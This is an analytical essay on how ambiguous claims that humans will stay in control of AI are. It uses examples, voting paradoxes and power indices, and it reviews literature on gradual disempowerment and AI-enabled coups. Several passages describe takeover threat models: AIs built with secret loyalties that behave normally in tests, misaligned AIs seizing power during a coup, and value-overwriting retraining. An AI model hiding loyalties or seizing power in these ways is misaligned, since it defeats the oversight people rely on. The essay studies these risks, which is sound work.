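# What "Humans Remain in Control" Can Mean in Writing on AI Risk

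## What the phrase is used to claim, and the terms needed to examine it

Research and commentary on AI risk deal with how advanced AI systems might harm people on a large scale. Much of this writing concludes either that humans will remain in control as AI grows more capable or that they will lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that even people who discuss loss of control at length often do not first define control or specify what someone would lose.

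Tom Davidson and Rob Wiblin have made claims that sound opposed about a world in which researchers have solved the problem of alignment, so that AI systems try to do what the people running them want. Davidson, who writes on AI and the concentration of power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it is hard to see how the leaders of states and of the top AI companies could lose their power in such a world. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in January 2026 that even with AIs that faithfully follow their operators' goals, humanity "could nonetheless end up losing control over its future". He was introducing the computer scientist David Duvenaud and summarising a paper Duvenaud had co-written.

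These sentences may not contradict each other. Davidson's sentence is about a few dozen people at the top of a few governments and firms, and Davidson grants that they may well gain power while most people lose it. Wiblin's sentence is about humanity, so both could be true of the same world at the same time. Some of the disagreement is real, since Davidson doubts that aligned AI would leave every human powerless and Duvenaud takes that possibility seriously. But nobody can tell how much of it is real until both sides say whose control they mean, and over what.

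### Intent alignment, principals and gradual disempowerment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that an AI is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". His usual example of failure is an AI that wants a great many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing. The property depends on the AI's motive, not its skill. An AI that misreads a request and books the wrong flight is still intent-aligned if it was trying to book the right one, while an AI that books the right flight only because its owner is watching is not. Within a few sentences, Christiano also moves from what "you" want to what "we" want to what humanity wants. That does no harm in conversation, but the three can differ, and an AI that is trying to do what one person wants may be working against what most other people want. A claim that AI is aligned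 is therefore incomplete until it names the person or body the AI is aligned with.

The person or body whose wishes an AI acts on is usually called its principal. The term comes from agency law, which, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, covers cases where one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and owes the principal loyalty. An AI system takes the agent's place, and it often has more than one principal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) counts the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, the operator and the end user, whose interests may conflict, and treats whose interests come first as partly a question of governance that no technical method can settle alone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) allows a wider use, in which anyone an AI system affects may also count as a principal. The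 narrower sense is better for examining claims about control because it distinguishes the people an AI obeys from the people it affects.

OpenAI made much the same distinction for its own models in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wanted the models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people might disagree with the result. Its reason was respect for human autonomy. If a model used OpenAI's view of the social good to decide which instructions to obey, the company argued, OpenAI would become a judge of morality at large. A model that perfectly follows this policy serves its principals, but whether it also serves humanity depends on what they ask for.

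Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. In the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues attribute it mainly to the arrival of machines that outcompete people in almost every social role, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship. No AI has to seek power or coordinate with others for this to happen. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud gave the example of a hospital that stops putting human surgeons in charge because doing so looks irresponsible once machines operate better. Many reasonable decisions like this could leave people with little part in running anything. Kulveit and co-authors make the separate argument that the process would occur even with intent-aligned AI.

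### What a claim of control leaves blank

"Humans will remain in control" has the grammar of a complete sentence, but it works more like a form with the boxes empty.

One term to specify is who has control. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a group, so in the same situation one group may be in control while another has lost it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote about exploring how the most advanced AI can "keep humanity in control", but "humanity" could mean every person, most people or whoever acts in their name. Warnings about AI leave the same question open. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. They represent human agency as a number between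 0 and 1, and acknowledge that this leaves unresolved how influence is spread among people. A middling score could describe a society where everyone has some say, or one where a handful of people have a great deal and the rest have none.

The phrase also leaves open what humans control. In much of the literature, control means being able to constrain, oversee or switch off the AI systems themselves. But people mostly care about control over downstream results, such as having food, courts that work, or the general course of their society. Chin and colleagues complain that authors often blur the two kinds of control and imply that losing the first leads to losing the second, without showing how. They give the analogy of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. People can also lose the second kind without losing the first. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake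 evidence have lost some control over their own work, though no AI has escaped anyone's command or gained any control for itself.

Claims about control can also refer to different levels of a system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), point to nuclear reactors, where automated tools handle the parts that need superhuman speed while people keep control of the overall system. The claim that humans control the reactor can therefore be true even though they do not control it from one millisecond to the next.

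A claim that humans are in control must also specify both how much influence they have and in what direction it takes things. The two are easy to confuse because a person with no influence cannot direct anything. But if ten people row a boat in ten directions, they supply all the force on it and may still take it nowhere that any of them wanted to go. Similarly, we could not tell from even a careful measurement of how much influence humans have whether they are moving toward an outcome they want.

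Another term is robustness, meaning how well the control would hold up when conditions change. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, distinguishes robust from unrobust control, and direct from indirect. Sienicki and Sienicki address "Humans Will Remain in Control" as an objection to worries about catastrophe. They reply that where safety relies on people stepping in, those people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. An organisation might keep full authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards, so it may never be willing to use that authority. The legal right to intervene is therefore weak evidence that anyone could, although this does not show that human control will fail.

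The last blank is whether control requires people to choose an outcome or only to receive it. Chin and colleagues require both, defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and then reliably achieve them. On this definition humanity does not control the sunrise, although nearly everyone wants the sun to rise and it always does. Davidson expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making in a world with aligned AI, and welcomes that. For Davidson, what matters is whether the decisions are good for humans or are what humans would have wanted. A reader who asked both whether humans are in control of such a world could well get two different answers, even if they agreed about what would happen in it.

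A claim about control is easier to check when it specifies who controls what, how far, and under which conditions. An engineer and a lawyer could check the claim that "the elected government can stop any AI system that runs the electricity grid, within a day, whenever it decides to, and keep the lights on by other means." "Humans are in control of the grid" is shorter but too vague for them to check.

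Four distinctions account for most of the trouble:

- Some humans can control an outcome that most people, or humanity acting as a body, do not control.
- A group can hold a share of the influence over an outcome, even all of it, without steering the outcome toward an end its members hold.
- Taking decisions in fact is different from being able to change them if one wanted to.
- Getting what one wants is different from being the one who decides it.

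### A country of 100 adults

An invented country of 100 adults illustrates the ambiguity. Five of them own all the AI firms, and every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

Two readers could disagree about whether humans are in control there. One says they are, because every AI in the country has a human principal and does as that person asks, and none has overruled anyone. The other says they are not, because 95 of the 100 adults own none of the firms, and no AI has to act on anything those 95 say.

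The two readers agree on every fact about the country, including the headcount, the register of owners and the record of what each AI did when its owner spoke. More data of that kind would change neither reader's mind. They differ in how they filled in the first blank, which becomes clear when each restates their answer without the phrase "in control". The first says that every AI has a human who directs it, and the second says that most adults direct none. Each can accept the other's sentence without changing their own.

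After the test, the readers may still disagree about which of the two facts matters more, or which one people ought to worry about. That disagreement is about values, and it is easier to discuss once it no longer looks like one about whether the machines obey.

A third reader might decline to answer without knowing more: whether the five owners agree with one another, whether the other 95 have votes and could use them to make the owners stop, and whether those 95 like what the AIs produce and had any part in choosing it. The set-up leaves all of this open, and different answers would describe different countries, so the reader has a real reason to wait. The question a reader asks first usually suggests what that reader means by control.

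### Equivocation

An ambiguous phrase does little harm on its own, because a listener can ask what the speaker meant, but it does more when an argument depends on it. Equivocation occurs when a word changes meaning between an argument's premise and its conclusion, so that the conclusion seems to follow but doesn't. For example, in "There is a fine for parking here, so parking here is fine," the word "fine" first means a penalty and then means acceptable.

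Nobody falls for that one, because the two senses of "fine" have nothing to do with each other. The senses of "in control" are close relatives, which makes the slip much harder to catch. Someone might argue about the country as follows:

1. Every AI does what a human asks.
2. So humans are in control.
3. Where humans are in control, the people decide their own future.
4. So the people of this country decide their own future.

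Step 2 follows from step 1 if "humans are in control" means that some human directs each AI, while step 3 is plausible if the phrase means that people in general direct what happens. Using one sense throughout exposes this shift in meaning. With the first sense, step 3 becomes the claim that the people decide their own future wherever some human directs each AI, and the country of 100 adults gives no reason to believe that. With the second sense, step 2 no longer follows from step 1.

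The pessimistic version, that machines control the country, fails in the same way, because every machine in the example does what one of five people tells it to. The argument for it is that ninety-five adults direct no AI, so humans are not in control, and that machines are in control wherever humans are not.

Finding an equivocation in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. The people of the country may in fact decide their own future, but the argument does not support that conclusion. It could if it had an added premise, for example that the five owners ask their AIs only for what a majority of the 100 adults has voted for, and that the votes settle every question that matters to the country's future. The conclusion would then follow, but someone would still have to show that the premise is true. Evidence that the AIs obey their owners would not be enough, because the premise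 is about what the owners ask for.

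## Which humans: some people, everyone, or humanity as a group

"Humans control AI" can mean that every AI has some human directing it (the some-human reading), that each human has some control over what AI does (the every-human reading), or that humanity as a group directs AI (the group reading).

In the country of 100 adults, every AI obeys one of the five owners, so humans are in control on the some-human reading. Suppose the other 95 adults have no votes, shares or other power over the owners. The every-human reading is then false, because 95 of the 100 adults have no control. The group reading is also false, because no assembly, party or ruler decides for all 100 adults, or even for the five owners, who run separate firms and answer to nobody, including one another.

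The every-human reading is not a stronger version of the some-human reading. Suppose each of the 100 adults gets a household AI that obeys them, while the AIs that run the army and the banks follow nobody's instructions. Everyone then has some control over some AI, but no human directs the most important systems.

An AI is always aligned with someone in particular, so alignment can also shift control from one group of humans to another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and treats this as enough to keep the system controllable. It warns, however, that developer-alignment may reduce control from the users' point of view. For example, a shopping assistant that steers customers toward its maker's products, as intended, is under the maker's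 control, and its customers have less control over what they buy than they may think.

If "humans" means everyone, keeping humans in control would take a lot of work to set up. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that a small number of decision-makers now make many of the consequential design decisions in AI. They propose collective input at each stage, from whether to build a system at all to its training data, its labels and the objectives it learns to pursue. They count the general public among the stakeholders. They also accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at a given stage, and want people to set those weights democratically too.

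### The quantifier error

Logicians call words like "every" and "some" quantifiers, and changing their order can change what a sentence means. For example, every person has a mother, but nobody is the mother of every person.

Let C(h, a) mean "h controls a", where a stands for an AI and h for a human or an organised body of humans. Two claims are then easy to confuse:

- ∀a ∃h C(h, a): for every AI, there is some human or body that controls it.
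- ∃h ∀a C(h, a): there is some human or body that controls every AI.

If one body controls every AI, then every AI has a body that controls it. The reverse does not follow. In the country of 100 adults, each AI has an owner who directs it, but no owner directs them all. "Humans control AI" can mean either claim, because it contains neither "every" nor "some" and a reader can supply them in either order.

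The gap matters because separately controlled systems can produce a result that none of their controllers wants. Suppose each of the five owners can tell an AI to build a data centre that draws cooling water from the same river. Each data centre earns its owner 3 units of profit, and the lost water costs every owner 1 unit. Whatever the other four do, an owner who builds gains 3 and loses 1, and so is 2 units better off than by not building. But if all five build, each earns 3 and loses 5, so they all end up 2 units worse off than if nobody had built, even though every AI did what its owner told it to do.

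Duvenaud similarly said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even if we can align AIs to particular people or groups, civilisation might still head toward outcomes that no one wants, probably ones that look like growth for growth's sake. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more general point that individually aligned systems can form a problematic collective, and that a well-aligned collective can still bring about bad results once it meets people, institutions and changing incentives. So even a body that could direct each AI individually might not control what they do together. None of this shows that such outcomes are likely. The owners might sign a treaty about the river, but then the treaty would be what prevented the bad outcome, and we could not infer that it existed from the fact that every AI obeys a human.

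The pessimist's version of the error is to infer from "nobody controls AI as a whole" that "some AI is beyond everyone's control". The river example is a counterexample, because nobody controls the total but no machine has disobeyed anyone.

### Bales on three ways to lose power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three things that might happen to people if AI systems gained a lot of power.

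Domination is illegitimate power over someone, where power means the ability to get a person to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Some power of this kind is legitimate, and Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets training and picks positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it.

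Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a good life for themselves, for instance to get food and shelter or to form social ties.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's lack of influence over the shape of civilisation. It would rule out influence through democratic consultation and through "the dictatorial whims of a single human". So humanity still has influence in Bales's sense even if one dictator's whims decide everything.

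That definition applies the some-human reading to the whole of civilisation. It suits Bales's purpose, because a paper about AI systems seizing power needs a term that separates worlds run by AI from worlds run by people. Bales says at the outset that a group of humans might use AI to seize power and so disempower everyone else, but sets that possibility aside as a different route. Under this definition, "humanity keeps its influence" does not imply a good outcome for most people.

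The three also don't always occur together. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. No one there has to suffer incapacitation, yet humanity has no say in the broadest sweep of events. The reverse could happen in the country of 100 adults. If the owners let the other 95 go hungry, those 95 suffer incapacitation, and domination as well if the owners can force them to obey, but humans still decide everything about the country's future. Domination and incapacitation happen to particular people, so someone could count the victims, whereas disenfranchisement happens to the species, and one sufficiently powerful person could be enough to prevent it.

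Bales also identifies an equivocation in the argument that powerful AI means powerless humans, and it applies to human owners as much as to machines. When one party gains power over others, those others lose power, but a party can gain the power to get things done without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and influential while many other people gain years of healthy life. So an argument that the five owners' growing abilities harm the other 95 needs a further step, such as the owners taking resources the 95 depend on.

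### How aligned AI could put a few people in charge

Alignment might make that further step easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI superior to humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, would create a severe risk of misuse if it were aligned. They define alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, A, and the argument then runs roughly as follows:

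1. An AGI aligned with A pursues A's goals.
2. It gives no weight to the goals of anyone outside A, so there is no limit to how badly those people may fare.
3. If a misaligned AGI would be powerful enough to disempower humanity, an aligned one would be powerful enough to let A disempower everyone else.

Misalignment offers some protection against this danger. A would-be dictator needs an AI that will reliably carry out a long plan, and an AI with other goals may not.

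One objection is that A could be everyone. If A contains every being whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside A for the AI to ignore. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this defeats the argument purely by definition, since an AI could be aligned, in their sense, without being a tool for some people against the rest.

They reply that, in practice, the techniques developers use to align AI do not determine who it ends up aligned with. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and anyone with the right access can use the same kind of training to overwrite the values instilled earlier. Ordinary users can look for prompts that get around a model's safeguards, customers with permission to retrain the model can do more, and designers can do more still because they can also reach its internal workings. The developers of constitutional AI,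 a method in which a language model rather than a person supplies the feedback, acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to train. An AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse might refuse to help. But people generally want assistants that do as they ask, and some safety researchers want systems that humans can always correct. Humans could also repurpose such systems.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is plausibly a tradeoff in which, other things being equal, more alignment lowers the risk that AI takes over but raises the risk that people misuse it. They call the matter speculative and looked at only a few techniques. They also identify measures that could reduce both risks, such as slowing competitive races between developers and requiring outside assessments before release. The tradeoff is therefore not an argument for leaving AI misaligned, but a success in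 alignment research can't simply be counted as a gain for "humans".

The clearest way for a few people to use aligned AI against everyone else is a coup. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a government needed many others to help, or at least to stand aside. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that a large AI workforce could remove that need, and it describes several ways to gain control of military AI. Officials might have the systems trained to obey a head of state instead of the law. A developer might build in a secret loyalty, so that an AI behaves normally in tests, serves one person at critical moments and passes that loyalty on to the systems it helps build. Or a state or company with much better hacking tools might take over another's machines.

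The article also points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions about the future. So a coup in one country would be a step toward extreme concentration of power, but might not lead to it. The scenario is useful here because it doesn't require any AI to disobey. If the plot succeeds, every AI involved has a human principal and does what that person wants. On the some-human reading, humans are in control before, during and after the coup.

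### Rule by a few and rule by none

Whether rule by a small group of humans is a different danger from a takeover by AI depends on what changes for the people being ruled. Suppose AI systems with aims of their own take the firms away from the five owners. The other 95 adults still direct no AI, so their say is unchanged.

Their prospects may have changed a great deal, though. Human rulers need air and food, may have children, and may simply care whether there are people in the future. Bales notes that people who care about humanity's continued existence now make many decisions, and that losing this would remove a safeguard against extinction. Human rulers could also be generous. 80,000 Hours grants that AI might produce so much wealth that most people would live better than today's richest, if those in charge allowed it, and that rulers with no fear of losing power would have less reason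 to torture dissidents. It does not find these possibilities especially compelling but thinks they are worth weighing. Sienicki and Sienicki add that concentrated power is not by itself proof of catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts either has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail.

The remedies also differ. Alignment research directly addresses an AI's goals, but it helps much less when a president wants the wrong thing and has an AI that obeys.

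However, people with no say depend on the goodwill of whoever has one, and it may not matter much to them whether that is a person or a machine. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes this point with a model of bargaining between humans and AI. As the AI stops depending on humans, its gains from trading with them fall to zero, so its treatment of them depends more on how much it cares about them. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take the AI's place in the model. The same variable then measures how much they care about everyone else, so the alignment problem applies to them instead of the AI.

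Older checks on rulers might no longer work. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting, because people have no valuable labour to withhold. Many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, but a government run by AI might preserve a dead ruler's values indefinitely.

A coup carried out with AI could also lead to AIs taking power themselves. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 post by Davidson, says that if AIs seized a country on someone's instructions and then handed power to that person, this would be evidence that alignment was working. But the reader thinks an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AIs to carry it out and could not easily use other people to control them.

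In deciding whether most people have any control, it is better to treat rule by AI and rule by a small group of people alike. Differences in how these rulers might treat people matter for estimating the risk of extinction, but being treated well is not the same as having a say. It is a mistake to count only rule by AI as a failure of human control, because a fully successful coup would then count as humans remaining in control.

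### Three voters and the will of a group

The broadest choice of A requires aligning AI with all of humanity, which assumes that there is something humanity wants. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses a case with three voters to show why asking everyone and going with the majority can fail to identify it.

Suppose a committee of three must decide whether an AI system should run a city's water supply. The members agree to approve the system if and only if it is reliable (p) and engineers could take over within an hour if it failed (q).

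| | p: it is reliable | q: engineers could take over | p and q: approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent. Ben thinks the system is reliable but doubts that engineers could take over, and Chloe thinks the reverse, so both vote against approval. Yet the majority views are that the system is reliable, that engineers could take over, and that these are not both true. A person who held all three views would be contradicting themselves.

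The same problem can arise in larger groups. If a country has 100 adults, of whom 34 accept both claims, 33 accept only p and 33 accept only q, then p and q each win with 67 votes, while "p and q" loses with 34.

The committee can avoid the contradiction in several ways, and they give different results:

- It can vote on p and on q and draw the conclusion from those results. It then approves the system, although two of its three members think that it shouldn't.
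- It can vote only on approval. It then rejects the system, although majorities think that both conditions are met.
- It can require unanimity on every question. It then contradicts itself on nothing and decides nothing, because the members agree on none of the three.

The same three people with the same opinions have produced a yes, a no and no answer, depending on the procedure. In this sense the group's will has to be constructed from the votes, and anyone free to choose the procedure after seeing the votes could choose the outcome. Pettit and Christian List, another philosopher, proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent group judgment on linked questions, such as p, q and "p and q", if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all voters alike and applies the same rule to every proposition.

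The problem doesn't arise when voters agree closely enough. If 90 of the 100 adults accept both p and q, a majority vote works. But a promise to align AI with humanity covers many linked questions on which people differ, and somebody has to choose how to combine their answers. Bachmann and colleagues find that in AI development this combining usually happens implicitly or not at all.

### Whether humanity is a group agent

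Some groups are organised so that they can form goals and judgments of their own and act on them. Philosophers call these group agents. A company, for example, has a board that sets its aims, rules for settling conflicts between its decisions, and staff who carry them out. If "humans control AI" means that humanity controls AI as a group, it can be true only if humanity is a group agent too.

At present, humanity does not seem to meet the conditions. It has no procedure for forming a judgment on behalf of all people. The United Nations General Assembly gives votes to states, not persons, and most of its resolutions are not binding. No body has the job of reconciling humanity's supposed decisions if they conflict, and there is no staff to carry them out. Chin and colleagues allow that a collective can be in control if it has some way of deciding on goals. They list a group's inability to "come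 together" to choose goals as one way to lack control altogether.

The best evidence on the other side comes from particular problems. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has ratified, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nearly 200 states, each of them a group agent, made an agreement and largely kept it, which could be described less cautiously as humanity setting itself a goal and reaching it. Under either description, the result can fairly be called shared control over one problem, and it took an organised effort to create.

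If humanity is not a group agent, then the optimist's claim that "humanity will remain in control" is already false when "humanity" means the group. The pessimist's claim that "humanity will lose control" is also doubtful, because nobody can lose what they never had, an objection that Chin and colleagues report from earlier writing on AI. A pessimist can still mean that people would lose the influence they now have as individuals and through their states, or the chance of ever forming a body that could act for everyone. Both losses would be serious, but predicting either one is a different claim and needs different evidence.

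The group reading may be too demanding. *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2004) describes democracy as a system that empowers the reasons people publicly recognise among themselves, rather than the will of the people as a collective agent. On this view, citizens who share no overall plan can still accept that certain considerations count in public argument, and can use elections and challenges to hold a government to them. Pettit applies the idea to international institutions as well as national ones, so it does not require a single people with a single government.

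The means of control can also be spread out. In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) describes what he calls a polycentric democracy, in which power is spread over many bodies, such as courts, an electoral commission and a central bank, and citizens ideally control both the constitution and the conduct of government. Pettit has also defended dispersed power against the charges that it undermines democratic control by the people and that so many veto points produce gridlock.

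If Pettit is right, the three-voter case is a weaker objection to shared control than it first appears. It shows that counting votes does not always give a group a coherent will, but people who can remove a government or take it to court may not need a coherent will to control it. In the country of 100 adults, the other 95 could gain some control over AI without agreeing on what it is for, if they could elect the officials who license the owners' firms and ask a court to overturn an owner's instructions.

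The reply is weaker for the whole world than for one country, because it relies on institutions that can make the powerful answer to challenges. If a court can overrule an AI company and the company obeys, citizens who can bring a case have some control, even without forming a single will. Someone in another country who is affected by the same company's systems may have no court to go to.

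## Having a share of influence and steering the outcome

A citizen who wins a lawsuit against an AI company, a shareholder whose vote carries a motion, and an owner who tells an AI to build another data centre all have influence, in the sense that the company would have acted differently without them. But people steer an outcome only if their combined influence moves it toward a goal they hold. Political philosophers encountered the problem of influence without steering long before anyone worried about AI, because people in democracies have influence over their governments and often dislike the results.

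### Influence, intention and institutions

Philip Pettit's *Three Conceptions of Democratic Control* (2008) is about what it takes for a people to control its government. The least demanding proposal is that the people need only have a causal influence on it. Pettit argues that this is too weak, giving the example of a thermostat that influences a room's temperature at random and so doesn't control it.

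Sharing the influence equally does not fix this. Pettit also imagines a government that gives people equal influence but frustrates whatever they support. Suppose the adults of a country vote on whether AI may mark school exams, and the government counts the votes fairly and then does the opposite. The result depends only on the votes, and each vote counts equally, yet the majority never gets its way. The voters might catch on and start voting for whatever they don't want. If the government kept reversing the result, the majority would then get its way every time, with the same amount of influence as before but now in the direction it wanted.

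At the other extreme, popular control could mean that the people form a joint intention and the government carries it out, as a builder follows a client's plans. Pettit considers this too demanding. A client is usually one person, whereas a people would have to form its plans as a body. The committee that voted on the water system shows how three sensible individuals can fail to do that. If control required a joint intention, hardly any population would control its government, even with good elections and courts, and we would need another word for what separates a working democracy from a dictatorship.

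Pettit settles on a middle position, in which institutions supply the direction. People don't need a joint plan if the rules under which they vote, object and appeal reliably push the government toward results they can accept. For example, a town might let any resident challenge a proposed building, and require an inspector to refuse plans that break the residents' shared rules on daylight and fire escapes. This keeps the town from filling up with firetraps, even though nobody has a plan for the whole town. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) still holds that citizens should share equally in disciplining what the state does in their name but need not command it collectively.

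### A direction that people accept

In his later work *Democratic influence* (2012), Pettit defines the middle position by dividing control into two elements, influence and direction. On this account, influence without a suitable direction is merely wayward. The political scientist Sean Ingham relays an example from the same book in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (2015). A man waving his hands in an intersection influences the traffic, probably by causing chaos, but a police officer who does the same controls the cars by getting them to move in a pattern.

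In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2012) sets conditions on both citizens' influence and the direction in which it steers the state. The influence must be individualised, so that each citizen can contest decisions personally. It must be unconditioned, which Pettit thinks depends on citizens being ready to resist. It must also be efficacious, which means protecting it from private lobbies and the distortions of electoral politics. Finally, it must push the state in a direction acceptable to citizens, or at least to those prepared to live on equal terms with others.

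Pettit uses "acceptable" to mean what people are disposed to accept, whether or not they ought to. Ingham agrees with that choice, since control over something should make it respond to people's actual attitudes. But this definition makes the condition very hard to meet. A Christian fundamentalist, a secular liberal, a hedge fund manager and an assembly-line worker may all sincerely want to live as equals, and there may still be no policy direction that all four will accept.

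Ingham argues that Pettit's own model of a working democracy delivers something weaker. In the model, the considerations that everyone recognises in public argument over time produce norms that everyone accepts, and institutions stop the government from adopting policies that violate them. These norms constrain the government, but a policy can respect all of them and still be acceptable to nobody. Suppose two citizens are considering three possible taxes on AI firms, x, y and z. One thinks only x is fair, and the other thinks only y is. They share no norm that forbids z, so the government can adopt it even though neither citizen accepts it.

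A citizen's change of mind in favor of a policy can even cause the government to abandon it. In Ingham's example, a government likes z best, then x, then y, and must obey any norm that both citizens accept. At first, both accept a norm of fair opportunity, which permits x and y but forbids z. Citizen 2 also accepts a norm of merit that permits only y. The government picks x, which citizen 2 finds unacceptable. Citizen 2 then drops both norms and adopts John Rawls's difference principle, on which inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. That principle permits only x, so citizen 2 now supports the current policy. But only citizen 1 still accepts the norm that forbids z, so the government switches to z. This is uncomfortably close to the government that frustrates whatever people support.

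Ingham considers an extra rule that would prevent this, called positive responsiveness. A citizen has a reason to choose x over y if they accept a norm that permits x and forbids y. Under the rule, policy may shift from x to y only if at least one citizen has gained a reason to choose y over x or lost a reason to choose x over y. Ingham proves that with three or more options, a government can follow this rule and obey every universally accepted norm only if one citizen is a dictator, meaning that policy always satisfies that citizen's norms, whatever the others think.

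The proof turns the problem into one about voting. Any ranking of the options corresponds to a series of norms, where the strictest permits only the top choice, the next permits the top two, and so on. A government that met both conditions without a dictator would then yield a voting rule that could select any option, and under which no voter could gain by misreporting a ranking and no voter would always get their way. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no such rule exists for three or more options.

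Ingham does not conclude that Pettit is wrong about control. Positive responsiveness looks like the easiest condition to give up, and the result might not apply to a government that also considers how strongly people hold their preferences.

The worry about acceptability does matter for claims about AI, though. If steering AI required everybody to accept where it was going, no arrangement in a divided world would count as steering, and a forecast that humans will fail to steer would come true whatever AI was like. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, uses a standard that is easier to meet. A future counts as chosen if it lies within the range of bargains that the dominant actors might have struck beforehand, even if it leaves none of them completely satisfied. This is much less democratic than Pettit's standard, because it considers only what powerful actors would accept.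 But an outcome that every powerful actor would have made concessions to avoid would still fail it.

### Shares of votes and shares of influence

Before asking where influence leads, we need to know how much of it people have, and the resources they hold can be a poor guide. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 votes in an AI company, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. Eli and Fay have equal voting power despite their unequal shares, because either of them can pass a motion with Dana, and neither can pass one without her.

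A member's vote is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, counts the winning groups in which a member's vote is critical and divides that number by the total for all members.

| Who votes yes | Votes | Result | Whose vote is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and Eli | 99 | passes | Dana, Eli |
| Dana and Fay | 51 | passes | Dana, Fay |
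| All three | 100 | passes | Dana |
| Eli and Fay | 50 | fails | nobody |
| Any one alone | 50 at most | fails | nobody |

When all three vote yes, the motion would still pass with 51 votes if Eli dropped out and with 99 if Fay did, so neither is critical. Without Dana it would have only 50 votes and fail, so Dana is critical. In total, Dana is critical three times and Eli and Fay once each. Dana therefore has three-fifths of the influence, or 60 per cent, while Eli and Fay have 20 per cent each, even though Eli has 49 votes and Fay has one.

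Small transfers of votes can greatly change these figures. If Eli sells one vote to Dana, the holdings become 51, 48 and 1. Dana can now pass or block anything alone, and has 100 per cent of the influence. If Dana instead sells one vote to Fay, the holdings become 49, 49 and 2. Any two members can then pass a motion, and each has a third of the influence.

The same thing could happen between people and machines. If people hold 49 of a company's 100 votes and funds run by AI hold 51, and each side votes as a bloc, people have nearly half the votes and no influence over any motion. If people held the 51 votes instead, the funds could own almost half the company and never win a vote that people opposed. So the claim that human owners of capital will keep their share needs a further assumption about the rules that turn capital into decisions.

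The index also has limits. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but Fay may always copy Dana, or may be so persuasive that the other two always copy Fay. It also measures only shares of influence, which add up to 100 per cent however much influence there is in total. Suppose the company starts to require all 100 votes for any motion. Each member now has a third of the influence, so Eli's share has risen from 20 per cent to 33. But Eli's vote still decides the result in just one of the four ways that the other two might vote. Eli's share rose because Dana lost influence. A relative gain or loss can therefore differ from an absolute one, and someone who reports that humans have lost influence needs to say which they mean.

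### Five owners with all the influence

Suppose now that humans hold all the influence. Each of the five owners in the country of 100 adults receives 10 a year, plus 3 if their own firm expands, minus 2 for every firm that expands, including their own. The loss of 2 might come from an overloaded power grid. If k of the other owners expand, an owner who holds back gets 10 − 2k, and an owner who expands gets 10 + 3 − 2(k + 1), which is 11 − 2k.

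| Other owners who expand | Holding back pays | Expanding pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

An owner always gets 1 more by expanding than by holding back, so all five expand. But each expansion also leaves each of the other four owners with 2 less, which lowers the group's total by 7. They end up with 3 each, when they could have had 10 each by all holding back.

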